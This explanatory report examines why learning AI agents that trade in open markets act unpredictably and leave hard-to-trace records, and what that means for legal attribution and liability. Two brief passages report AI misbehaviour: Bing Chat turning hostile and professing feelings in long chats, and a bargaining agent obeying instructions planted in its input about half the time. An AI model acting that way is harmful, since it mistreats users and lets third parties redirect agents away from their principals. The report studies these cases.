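# Unpredictable and Hard-to-Trace Decisions by Learning AI Agents in Open Multi-Party Systems

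## What are unpredictability and traceability, and why does the law need them?

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to buy stock, set prices, trade and deal with customers. Most current agents run on models that learned their behaviour from data, and some agents now interact with other companies' agents. Such agents are often unpredictable, meaning that people cannot say in advance, in the detail they need, what the agents will do. Their actions may also lack traceability, which is the ability to follow an outcome back through recorded steps to the systems and persons behind it.

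Unpredictability and traceability matter to lawyers because the rules on contracts, damage and official decisions were developed for people, whom a court can question about what they knew, what they meant and why they acted. A court cannot call an AI agent as a witness, so it has to rely on records, tests and the testimony of people who may not have known that the agent was making a decision.

### A purchase at ten times the price

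In a hypothetical example, a pump manufacturer runs a purchasing agent instructed to keep the warehouse stocked with a certain valve at the best available price. The usual price is €12. One night, on an open online marketplace, the agent exchanges about forty messages with the agents of three suppliers as they negotiate, then orders 2,000 valves from one of them at €120 each. The bill is €240,000, when the manufacturer would have expected about €24,000. Nobody at any of the four companies read a message before the order went through. In the morning, the manufacturer refuses to pay and the supplier insists on its contract.

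### Written rules and learned models

An older firm might have done this job with a short program that orders 2,000 valves from the cheapest listed supplier when fewer than 500 remain, unless the price is above €15. Anyone who can read the code can tell that it won't order at €120. If the programmer forgot the price limit, a reader can find the omission and fix it.

To make a learned model, developers instead set up a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure then gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a spam filter as an example. People label e-mails as spam or not spam, training extracts patterns from the labelled messages, and the finished filter uses those patterns to sort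 new mail, without any developer writing down what makes a message spam.

*The responsibility gap*, Matthias's 2004 article that started much of the later debate, contrasts neural networks with expert systems, which are programs that hold facts and if-then rules supplied by human specialists. An expert system stores this knowledge as explicit symbols that an engineer can inspect and correct at any time. A neural network has no such symbols, so although an engineer can see all its weights, they have to infer what the weights represent by feeding in test cases and observing the outputs. Researchers have since learned to interpret parts of a network's interior, but this still falls far short of the line-by-line check that a written program allows.

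European law makes nearly the same distinction. Recital 12 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, excludes systems that run only on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Commission's guidelines nevertheless count expert systems as AI, because these systems draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists encoded. So a system can legally count as AI even if it consists of rules that a person can read.

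Training may end before release or continue afterwards. The European Commission treats self-learning during use as an optional feature of an AI system, and notes that a system that has adapted may produce different results for the same inputs. The pump firm's agent falls between these two cases. Its weights stay fixed, but it keeps notes on earlier negotiations and retrieves them before the next one, so its behaviour can change over time even though nobody has altered the model.

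### From a model to an agent among strangers

A model on its own returns an output, such as a paragraph or a score. It becomes the core of an agent when other software turns its outputs into actions (sending a message, placing an order) and feeds the results back to the model as its next input. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of work by an OECD expert group, describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed and adapt to changing inputs.

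UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws for states to adopt, attributes unpredictability to the kind of instruction people give. The guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting distinguishes systems that perform predefined actions from AI systems that pursue predefined objectives. The pump firm set an objective, a full warehouse at the best price, and let the agent choose how to achieve it. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from that freedom, so a firm cannot remove the unpredictability entirely without going back to something like the short program.

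Open multi-party environments add a further difficulty. These are settings, such as a market or the web, where agents of different owners meet and no one controls or sees all of them. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) contrasts open environments, in which autonomous entities must interpret norms and expectations independently, with closed, centrally designed systems of several agents. A company whose own robots share a warehouse can stop them all, read all their logs and give them common rules. The pump firm can examine its own agent and the messages that reached it, but not the suppliers' models or the instructions the suppliers gave them. The marketplace operator may hold every message but none of the models.

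*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that methods for managing risk in multi-agent systems are still being researched, and that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable.

### Predicting, replaying, explaining, assigning

In the dispute over the valves, people will ask four questions that everyday speech tends to run together.

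| Task | The question about the valves | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Will the agent pay €120 tonight? | Knowledge of the agent and of whatever it is about to meet |
| Replay | If the night runs again under the same conditions, does the agent place the same order? | The exact software, instructions, notes and messages, and a system that repeats itself |
| Explain | What led to the price of €120? | Evidence about causes |
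| Assign | Whose purchase is it? | A legal rule, and a link to an identifiable person |

Success at one task guarantees little about the others. If the agent's model has fixed weights and no random element, engineers who saved everything can replay the negotiation a hundred times and get €120 every time, but still not know which of the forty messages was decisive. The guide from UNCITRAL obscures this case because it offers "rule-based" as another name for a deterministic system, one that always gives the same output for the same input. A trained network can be deterministic in that sense without containing any rule that a person wrote, and a system that follows a clearly written rule can be non-deterministic if the rule tells it to choose at random.

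A decision can also be explained when replaying it gives a different result. Many agents choose their words partly at random, which makes them non-deterministic, meaning that the same input and recorded state can lead to different outputs. A second run might end at €12 per valve. The saved messages could still show that the supplier's agent quoted €120 for a box of ten and that the purchasing agent entered this as the price of a single valve. That is a causal explanation, an account of what produced the decision. It supports a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. If the supplier's agent had quoted a price per valve, the order would probably have gone through at €12.

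A justification, by contrast, is an account of why the decision is acceptable under a rule. The mix-up over boxes explains the price but does not justify the purchase. The purchase might still be justified, whatever happened inside the model, if the other two suppliers had run out of valves and a halted production line would have cost the firm far more than €240,000.

Standard records often lack the detail that replay requires. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and AI systems. It found no platform whose default record identifies everything that shapes an agent's behaviour (model version, instructions, tools, sources of retrieved information, settings) by a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change. Many of the platforms for AI systems keep version numbers, but the contents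 can change while the version number stays the same. Even a perfect record kept by the pump firm would leave out the three suppliers' agents.

How well an agent's behavior can be predicted depends on the level of detail. The firm's engineers may know from testing that the agent overpays badly in about one negotiation in a thousand, but not which one. In many damage claims, courts test for foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm, and a firm with the one-in-a-thousand figure on file has anticipated it. Matthias dismissed this sort of knowledge, arguing that the fact that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. He may have been right about moral blame for a single event, but he dismissed such knowledge too quickly for legal purposes.

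Legal attribution, which treats the act of an automated system as the act of a particular person, can succeed when everything else has failed. UNCITRAL notes that an output can be attributed to a person who is unaware of the individual operations that led to it. The pump firm can therefore be the buyer even if no engineer finds out how the price was reached. Attribution can also fail when the cause is known. Investigators might establish that a false claim of scarcity drove up the price and trace the claim to one marketplace account, then discover that whoever opened the account gave an invented name.

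### Two meanings of "traceability"

Legal texts use "traceability" in two senses. In the guide to its Model Law, UNCITRAL presents it as the ability to trace an output "to the will of a particular party", and reports that difficulty in doing so has raised doubts about the validity of automated contracts. A log alone cannot remove those doubts, because forty recorded messages between machines show what someone at the pump firm wanted only through the instruction that started the agent.

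*Article 12* of the AI Act treats traceability as record-keeping. Systems the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to ensure "a level of traceability" of their functioning. The duty takes effect in December 2027 for one group of these systems and in August 2028 for another. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An inspector could learn from these entries when the system ran and who checked the result, but not why the system treated two faces as the same.

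Some definitions join the two meanings. Azarang quotes a security standard from NIST, the American standards institute, under which one can trace actions "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour, with a link to the responsible parties. Casper and colleagues instead list "traceable identity" and "auditability" as separate principles for managing agents. The separation is useful because a firm can fail at either one alone. The invented name on the marketplace account, for example, is a failure of identity that the pump firm could not fix with any amount of logging.

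A complete trail can also show that a firm acted carelessly. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends the requirement beyond what a system did to how its makers built it and for what purpose. Suppose the pump firm's records go back that far and show that it released a new version of the agent without ever testing it in a negotiation. Azarang treats "justifiability", whether the evidence available at the time supported the release, as separate from traceability, and as the only property of its kind that can lead to the conclusion that a release was not justified.

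### What courts and reviewers need from each task

Contract law often depends on what a party intended and knew. Nobody at the pump firm intended to pay €120, and nobody at the supplier knew of the offer when its agent accepted. A court therefore has to ask what the people who configured and deployed the agents expected, or should have expected, when they did so. This makes prediction relevant to a contract claim, along with assignment, which determines who the parties are. UNCITRAL's Model Law provides rules for such cases and separates the question of whose act it was from the question of who is liable for it.

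Suppose instead that the firm pays, and sues the company that sold it the agent for the extra €216,000. Foreseeability now depends on what a reasonable developer could have predicted. To decide causation, the court needs an explanation of whether a flaw in the software produced the price or whether a sound agent would have reached the same price, given how the suppliers' agents behaved. The most direct test would be to replay the night with the flaw repaired and everything else unchanged. If replay is impossible, the parties must argue about causation from indirect evidence.

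Reviewing a decision depends on knowing the reasons for it. Hardly anyone has a right to an explanation for a high valve price, but a public authority might use a similar agent to sift bids, and the agent might reject a small trader's bid. The trader will want to know why, and a reviewing body will have to judge whether the reason is acceptable under the procurement rules. Drawing on research into public administration, Cranefield and Oren divide holding someone to account into an information phase, a debate in which the other side questions the account, and a judgment. Logs help with the information phase, but the debate requires somebody who can answer follow-up questions, and it may be unclear who that is when an agent made the choice.

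### The origin of the "responsibility gap"

Matthias started from the view that a person is rightly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between manufacturer and operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. The manufacturer is responsible for anything outside the specification. For example, someone who burns down the house by using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

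Machines that learn during use upset this division. Matthias imagined an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed meeting and a large financial loss. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had altered its own settings to suit the building's traffic, and that nobody could have predicted or controlled what it did that day. Such systems learn by trial and error, so no manufacturer can promise to eliminate their mistakes. The maker also loses influence to the machine's surroundings, and a software agent may act where its maker cannot even observe it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

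The pump firm and its software vendor could each give the same reply as the elevator manufacturer. But Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* such elevators without proper warning of the dangers. This moves the focus from the single unpredictable act to the earlier decision to put the machine to work, which people did control. Matthias also treated moral and legal responsibility together for most of the article, but the law can hold people liable for harm without finding that they controlled the event. Many legal systems do this with keepers of dangerous animals, so someone may be liable even when no one is to blame.

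## Why can one learning agent not be predicted from its code?

The pump firm's engineers can read every line of the short program that runs their purchasing agent. It sends the firm's instruction, the saved notes and the latest supplier message to a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text), then turns the model's reply into a message or an order. Neither €120 nor boxes of ten appears in the code. The price depended on the model's weights, the notes, some random draws and how busy the server was that night, none of which an engineer can find by reading the code.

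### Behaviour stored in weights

The weights of a finished network are hard to interpret, and so is the process that set them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them many times, each time to reduce the error. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that even designers with full access to this process may not understand how the network learned, so disclosing the process would not be enough to explain it.

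Stein and Raidl trace the gap partly to three features of training. Small differences in the starting weights can lead to quite different networks, each adjustment depends on the weights that earlier adjustments produced, and the result is sensitive to the training data. They argue by analogy with complex systems in nature, not from measurements, and conclude only that some of the opacity may be irreducible. Still, a vendor can hand over its code, data and weights without showing how the agent will answer a message it has never received.

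### Training that leaves several behaviours open

Training data cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. Developers therefore test the network on examples held back from training and, as Stein and Raidl describe, usually deploy it if it does well. Two networks can do equally well on that test and still behave differently in situations the test doesn't cover.

Suppose the vendor had trained the purchasing agent twice, from different starting weights. Both versions pay sensible prices in every test negotiation, where suppliers always quote per valve. The first time a supplier quotes per box of ten, one version divides the price by ten and the other does not. The firm could not have used the code, training data or test score to tell which version it was buying, because these are the same for both. Researchers call such training underspecified, because more than one behaviour fits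 the data equally well.

Once somebody has thought of quotes priced per box, the vendor can add them to its tests. But on an open marketplace, strangers word their own offers, and no list of tests will cover every wording.

### Change after testing

The purchasing agent rereads its notes before each negotiation, so a test in March covers only the agent with the notes it had then. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which profiled 26 models from four vendors, reports that a model may reverse an earlier decision when it receives its own previous output as context. The models differed sharply in how they handled this earlier output. The firm therefore cannot assume that a note recording a good decision will lead to another good decision.

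An agent's behavior can also change within a single conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tone of Microsoft's Bing Chat drifted in long conversations. The chatbot sometimes became hostile or professed feelings for users, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. A test of short conversations would probably have missed the problem.

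Other changes come from people. Rabanser and colleagues point out that providers often update their models, that each update can alter reliability in ways an accuracy score does not show, and that even a minor edit to an agent's instructions can change what it does. A firm that rents its model may not control when it is updated. If an agent keeps training during use, like the elevator Matthias imagined, its weights also change.

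### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token. A token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score and T is the temperature. If two candidates have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the first candidate's probability rises to about 99% at 0.5, and at 0 the software always picks it.

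Setting the temperature to 0 is a simple way to reduce randomness, but some agents may work best with a little of it, and not every user can change the setting. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of software that finds patient details in medical notes, used models through an Amazon cloud service. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, did not accept the temperature setting. The service also offered no seed, a number that makes a random draw repeatable.

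### Why answers differ even with sampling off

A hosted model can give different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0. The best-known explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab wrote in September 2025.

The root cause of this unpredictability is rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a network with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would round 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,230 + 8 to 1,240.

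A graphics chip divides a network's sums among many processing units. For efficiency, a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. Each unit can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some units idle, so the software may split one sum among several units and then combine the parts. This changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the result. The pump firm's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time, even though the content of their messages does not affect it.

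Thinking Machines Lab ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got identical results every time. This was evidence against the explanation many engineers had given for varying answers, that the order of addition depended on which parallel unit finished first. The part of the software that computes a model's answers is deterministic given every request in the batch, but the system is non-deterministic for a customer, who sees only their own request.

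A change in the last digits usually has no visible effect, but it can reverse the order of two candidate tokens whose scores are almost equal. The model computes everything that follows from text that includes the new token, so the two answers can keep diverging. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same drift passing from layer to layer inside the network until it affects the words.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

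The fix rewrites the operations that add up numbers so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how LMSYS has since built the approach into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a set of notes by an engineer, describes similar methods in a Chinese open model. However, *CoRun* (2026) found that fixing the order of addition slowed every operation it measured.

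The fix also holds only for one setup. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics chips can change the answers noticeably. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) discusses two implementations whose outputs differ from each other, even though each one always gives the same output for the same input. If a court orders a replay three years after the valve purchase, the engineers will need the old machines and software as well as the old messages.

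### How small differences compound

An agent makes many choices in a row, and two runs can diverge at any of them. Suppose the purchasing agent wrote twenty of the forty messages that night, and that two runs which have agreed so far have a 0.95 probability of agreeing on its next message. The probability that they agree on all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so nearly two in three repeat runs would differ from the original somewhere.

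*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of agents that probe software for weaknesses, gives the general rule that if no decision recurs with probability above κ, two runs agree on all L decisions with probability at most κ^L. Because L is the exponent, removing some decisions generally increases agreement more than making each one slightly steadier. In the valve example, raising the agreement per message from 0.95 to 0.96 increases total agreement from 36% to 44%, while halving the number of messages increases it to 60%. A fixed rule in ordinary code, such as a price ceiling, removes a decision from the model.

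Runs that diverge can still reach the same outcome. Two negotiations may use different words in every message and both end at €12. The 36% is therefore the chance of an identical transcript, and the chance of the same price may be much higher. Experiments would have to measure how much higher.

### The same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran as an agent on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 wherever the model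 allowed it.

Their measure of outcome consistency uses p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. The score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the outcome never varies in either case. The score is 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 0 at p = 0.5, where success and failure are equally likely.

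Five runs give only a rough estimate of p. The observed share of successes must be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run will sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row, and its average score over many tasks would be 0.2 instead of the correct 0. The published scores therefore make erratic agents look slightly steadier than they are.

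Even so, outcome consistency was low across all the models. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Over two years of new models, a combined score that also covers robustness and the accuracy of the agents' confidence rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

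The group's online dashboard shows how accuracy and consistency can diverge. The figures below come from Princeton HAL's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming three runs per task, which fits the dashboard's percentages better than the five runs in the paper.

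| Model and release | Successful runs | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 |

The success rate nearly quadrupled, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five, a difference that could easily be chance. But this measure doesn't capture a real improvement. By the same arithmetic, Claude 3 Haiku succeeded every time on at most three of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it kept failing. The measure is reasonable for Rabanser and colleagues, who wanted to separate consistency from ability, but a firm choosing an agent would care more about how many tasks it completes every time.

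They also answer the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails is consistent by definition, but current agents are far from never failing on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether they fail on the same known tasks or on different ones each time.

### Same verdict, different action

Two studies from 2026 looked at agents' actions, which give more detail than success or failure alone. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an e-mail and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the details the agents entered into them,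 such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69. Vague requests made the details even less consistent. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps in 60% of cases.

Yagubyan found that failure was associated with variation in the sequence of tools but not in the details, and calls the latter benign. That may be true of office tasks, where searching for "Alice" or "alice" returns the same contact. But in a purchase order the details are the price and the quantity, and an agent that used the right tool with the wrong number would have caused the pump firm's dispute.

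Medical orders, like purchase orders, can vary between runs of the same task. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on 50 simulated hospital tasks, five times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. At temperature 0.7, the agent using the larger model placed an order in at least one run on 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of these tasks, the agent placed an order in some runs but not in others, and on 28 the medical content differed, such as the dose or the substance to be tested. The benchmark marked every run as a failure on 22 of the 43 tasks, despite the differences in orders.

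These were weak models, compressed to run on a single consumer chip, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not expect the rates they measured to hold elsewhere. They also found no task on which an agent changed what it ordered between runs and still passed every run. A more capable agent can be much more consistent. *ARIA* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test the screens in cars, ran six scenarios five times each. Three scenarios gave the same result every time, and two more gave the same result in four of the five runs. Most of the runs that differed stopped with an error rather than reaching a conflicting verdict.

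Bellibatlu and colleagues also confirmed the server effect. They sent 20 identical requests at temperature 0 in each of twelve test conditions. The answers were identical in all twelve conditions when the machine handled one request at a time, but differed in four when other traffic was running.

### Deterministic and still unpredictable

Suppose the firm removes every source of randomness. It buys its own server, fixes the order of addition, sets the temperature to 0 and freezes the notes. The agent is now deterministic, and engineers can replay any negotiation exactly. They still cannot predict what it will pay in a new negotiation, because the only dependable way to learn how the network responds to a message is to run it on that message, and the suppliers have not yet written their messages.

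Testing an agent on messages similar to those it is expected to receive helps predict its behaviour only if similar inputs lead to similar outputs, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a language model, then ran the model under fixed rules. Runs that started almost identically separated in sudden jumps, though they all stayed within a limited range. The researchers interpret this as a sign of chaos, in which tiny initial differences in a system with fixed rules grow until long-range prediction fails. In the textbook case, a gap of size d grows to about d·exp(λt) after a time t, with λ above zero. If the gap doubles at every step, it is about a thousand times larger after ten steps. Networks of interacting agents can also behave chaotically, for different reasons.

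The experiment altered numbers, not words, so it does not measure how often a supplier's change of phrasing would alter a firm's purchase. Rabanser and colleagues tested something closer to this by rewording their tasks in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations and typing errors but the same meaning. Most of the leading models handled the rewording well on the airline tasks, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. The airline setting allows only a few actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on the open web a misreading can send the agent off on a different search.

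### Single decisions and frequencies

Randomness does not rule out prediction. A casino can predict its takings without predicting any single roll of a die, and insurers work in the same way. One could therefore object to everything above that a firm needs to know only how often its agent goes wrong. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues along these lines about language models in general, opposing forced determinism and calling for study of the full distribution of a model's outputs.

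An agent's overall success rate can stay stable across repeated runs even when its individual answers change. *MemCode* (2026) ran a test of 1,540 questions about long conversations six times at temperature 0, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points. The first two runs got 1,200 and 1,199 questions right, but individual answers had changed, since accuracy on questions about time fell by almost a point while accuracy on two other kinds rose. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) found similarly stable rates in agents that bargain on a user's behalf. Over three rounds, one model succeeded in 54%, 54% and 56% of cases and another in 30%, 30% and 29%. Rates based on fewer cases were less stable. When someone else had planted instructions in the second model's input, it obeyed them in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases.

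It would help the pump firm to know that the agent makes one bad purchase per thousand negotiations. Over 10,000 negotiations, the firm could expect about ten bad purchases, and usually between four and sixteen. It could then set money aside, buy insurance or decide the agent is not worth the risk.

The rate still does not show in advance which purchases will be bad. In principle, the agent could flag them by reporting low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents to rate their confidence after each task, and found that recent models had become much better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. A firm that used such ratings to decide which purchases to send to a human buyer would gain little.

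Measuring the failure rate also takes many test runs. If an agent fails once in a thousand negotiations, five test runs will show no failure 99.5% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the firm needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. It may have to start again after an update to the model or a new set of notes.

Those runs must also resemble future negotiations. Rabanser and colleagues explain that to calculate the reliability of an aircraft part or a reactor, engineers rely on a clear definition of failure, known operating conditions and a known mix of demands on the system. Agents on the open web lack all three. A failure rate measured with honest suppliers who quote per valve could be accurate and still badly mislead the firm once a supplier discovers that the agent misreads per-box quotes and starts quoting per box every time.

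## Why do several learning agents together behave less predictably?

Suppose that in March the pump firm's purchasing agent notes that one supplier lowers its price after two refusals, and from then on it always refuses twice. By April the supplier's agent has noticed this pattern and raised its opening price for this customer by 20%. The purchasing agent still gets its discount, but following the note, which was correct in March, now costs the firm money because the discount starts from a higher price. Once the purchasing agent tries something else, the supplier's agent will have to learn again too.

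Each agent's learning changes the situation the other agent is learning about. In a stable setting, an agent's estimates improve with experience, and it can eventually settle on what works. When both agents are learning, their experience goes out of date, partly because they act on it. To forecast the purchasing agent's next offer, an engineer would have to forecast the supplier's agent, whose next offer depends on what the purchasing agent does. On an open marketplace, the engineer also cannot see the supplier's notes.

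Random draws inside a single agent make such forecasts harder, but a group of learning agents can be unpredictable without any randomness at all.

### How a tiny gap grows

The standard example of chaos is a simple rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by one millionth.

| Steps | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
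|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The gap shrinks at some steps and grows at others, but on average it doubles with each step. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, which takes it from one millionth to the full width of the range. A forecast based on a starting measurement accurate to within a millionth is therefore good for ten steps but useless after twenty. Forecasting ten more steps would require measuring the start about a thousand times more precisely.

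Replaying such a system is easy by comparison, because anyone who starts from exactly 0.3 and rounds identically gets the same sequence every time.

### Learners that never settle

*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) gives an early example of this behaviour in two learning agents that repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors. Each agent keeps a running score for each of its three moves. Rewards from a move change its score, and the effect of old rewards slowly fades. The agent picks moves with probabilities that favour higher scores, using the same exponential rule that language models use to pick tokens. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the researchers varied the reward for a tie. Neither agent knows the rules or the other's strategy, so each learns only from its own rewards.

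In game theory, the stable solution is to play each move a third of the time. Depending on the payoffs, the agents settled on this solution, cycled endlessly or became chaotic. When one agent's payoff for a tie was 0.5, the pair cycled if the other's was 0.025 and became chaotic if it was −0.365. The equations average over the random choice of moves, so the chaos comes from the learning alone. Sato and Crutchfield expected unpredictability to dominate in larger and more varied groups, though they had analysed only two agents.

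Twenty years later, Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved a theorem about larger groups. Their agents all forecast the same quantity, and the forecasts themselves change it, as when hedge funds forecast a price and then trade on the forecast. After each round, every agent adjusts its model to reduce its error, and a learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Each agent has some influence on the outcome, which for a fund could be its capital. Under the theorem, for any fixed learning rate, however small, the system becomes chaotic once the agents' total influence is large enough. If each new agent adds a fixed amount of influence, adding enough agents will make the system chaotic.

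Several learning agents together behave less predictably because their combined corrections can overshoot the target. Suppose the outcome is 30 units too high and each agent's correction lowers it by 2. One agent alone approaches the target gradually, but forty agents correcting at once lower the outcome by 80, far past the target, and in the next round they all correct in the other direction. In the simplified system that Piliouras and Yu used for the proof, the pace of adjustment is proportional to η(1 + L), so adding agents speeds up corrections just as a higher learning rate would. Adding agents can also move the resting point, though by less and less as L grows.

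In their numerical example, with a learning rate of 0.05 and an influence of 1 per agent, the formula gives a stable resting point for up to eight agents and an unstable one for nine or more. Their simulation with a total influence of 14 was chaotic, and remained so when the agents had only noisy estimates of their errors.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. All agents use the same update rule and the same learning rate, their models have only two inputs, and in the proof they start from identical models, so they all err in the same direction at once. Adding agents must also increase their combined influence. If a hundred funds divide the capital that ten used to manage, L has not grown and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also uses a fairly weak definition of chaos. It requires an uncountable set of starting points whose paths keep approaching each other and separating again, but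 that set can be so thin that almost all other starting points lead to a regular cycle.

Piliouras and Yu also proved that a given group of agents does settle if their learning rates are small enough, even if the rates differ somewhat. Agents can therefore make the system settle by choosing rates small enough for the size of the group, but an agent in an open environment may not know that size.

Agents could instead vary their learning rates. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) examined a very large population choosing between two routes that get slower as more people take them. The agents learn faster when the routes have performed about equally and more slowly when one has been clearly better, but chaos persisted. However, the rates in this model never shrink towards zero, and earlier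 work had proved that some learners settle if their rates keep falling. A firm might not want such an agent, because once it has almost stopped learning, it can no longer follow a changing market.

### Bidding software in advertising auctions

In online advertising, large numbers of learning agents with different owners already interact. Advertisers rarely enter bids themselves and instead give a goal to bidding software, called an autobidder, which adjusts its bids over many auctions. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) studied autobidders that try to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the items they win are worth to the advertiser.

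The simplest case has two bidders and two items. Each bidder values its favourite item at 2 and the other item at 1, and their favourites differ. A bidder multiplies both values by the same number, m, to get its bids, so with m = 1.5 it bids 3 and 1.5. The highest bidder wins an item and pays the second-highest bid. If both bidders use the same m, each wins its favourite and pays the other's bid, which is m, leaving a surplus of 2 − m. The software bids more aggressively after a surplus and less aggressively after overpaying:

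m (next round) = m × exp(η(2 − m))

At m = 2, each bidder pays exactly what its item is worth, and m stops changing. Whether the bidders reach this point depends on the learning rate η. Each round multiplies a small deviation from 2 by about 1 − 2η, so the deviation shrinks away if η is below 1. If η is above 1, each correction overshoots by more than the original error. At η ≈ 1.1, the bidders can alternate forever between m = 1 and m = 3. At η = 1.5, the simulated bids no longer follow a repeating pattern, and Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the system is chaotic for η from about 1.61 upwards.

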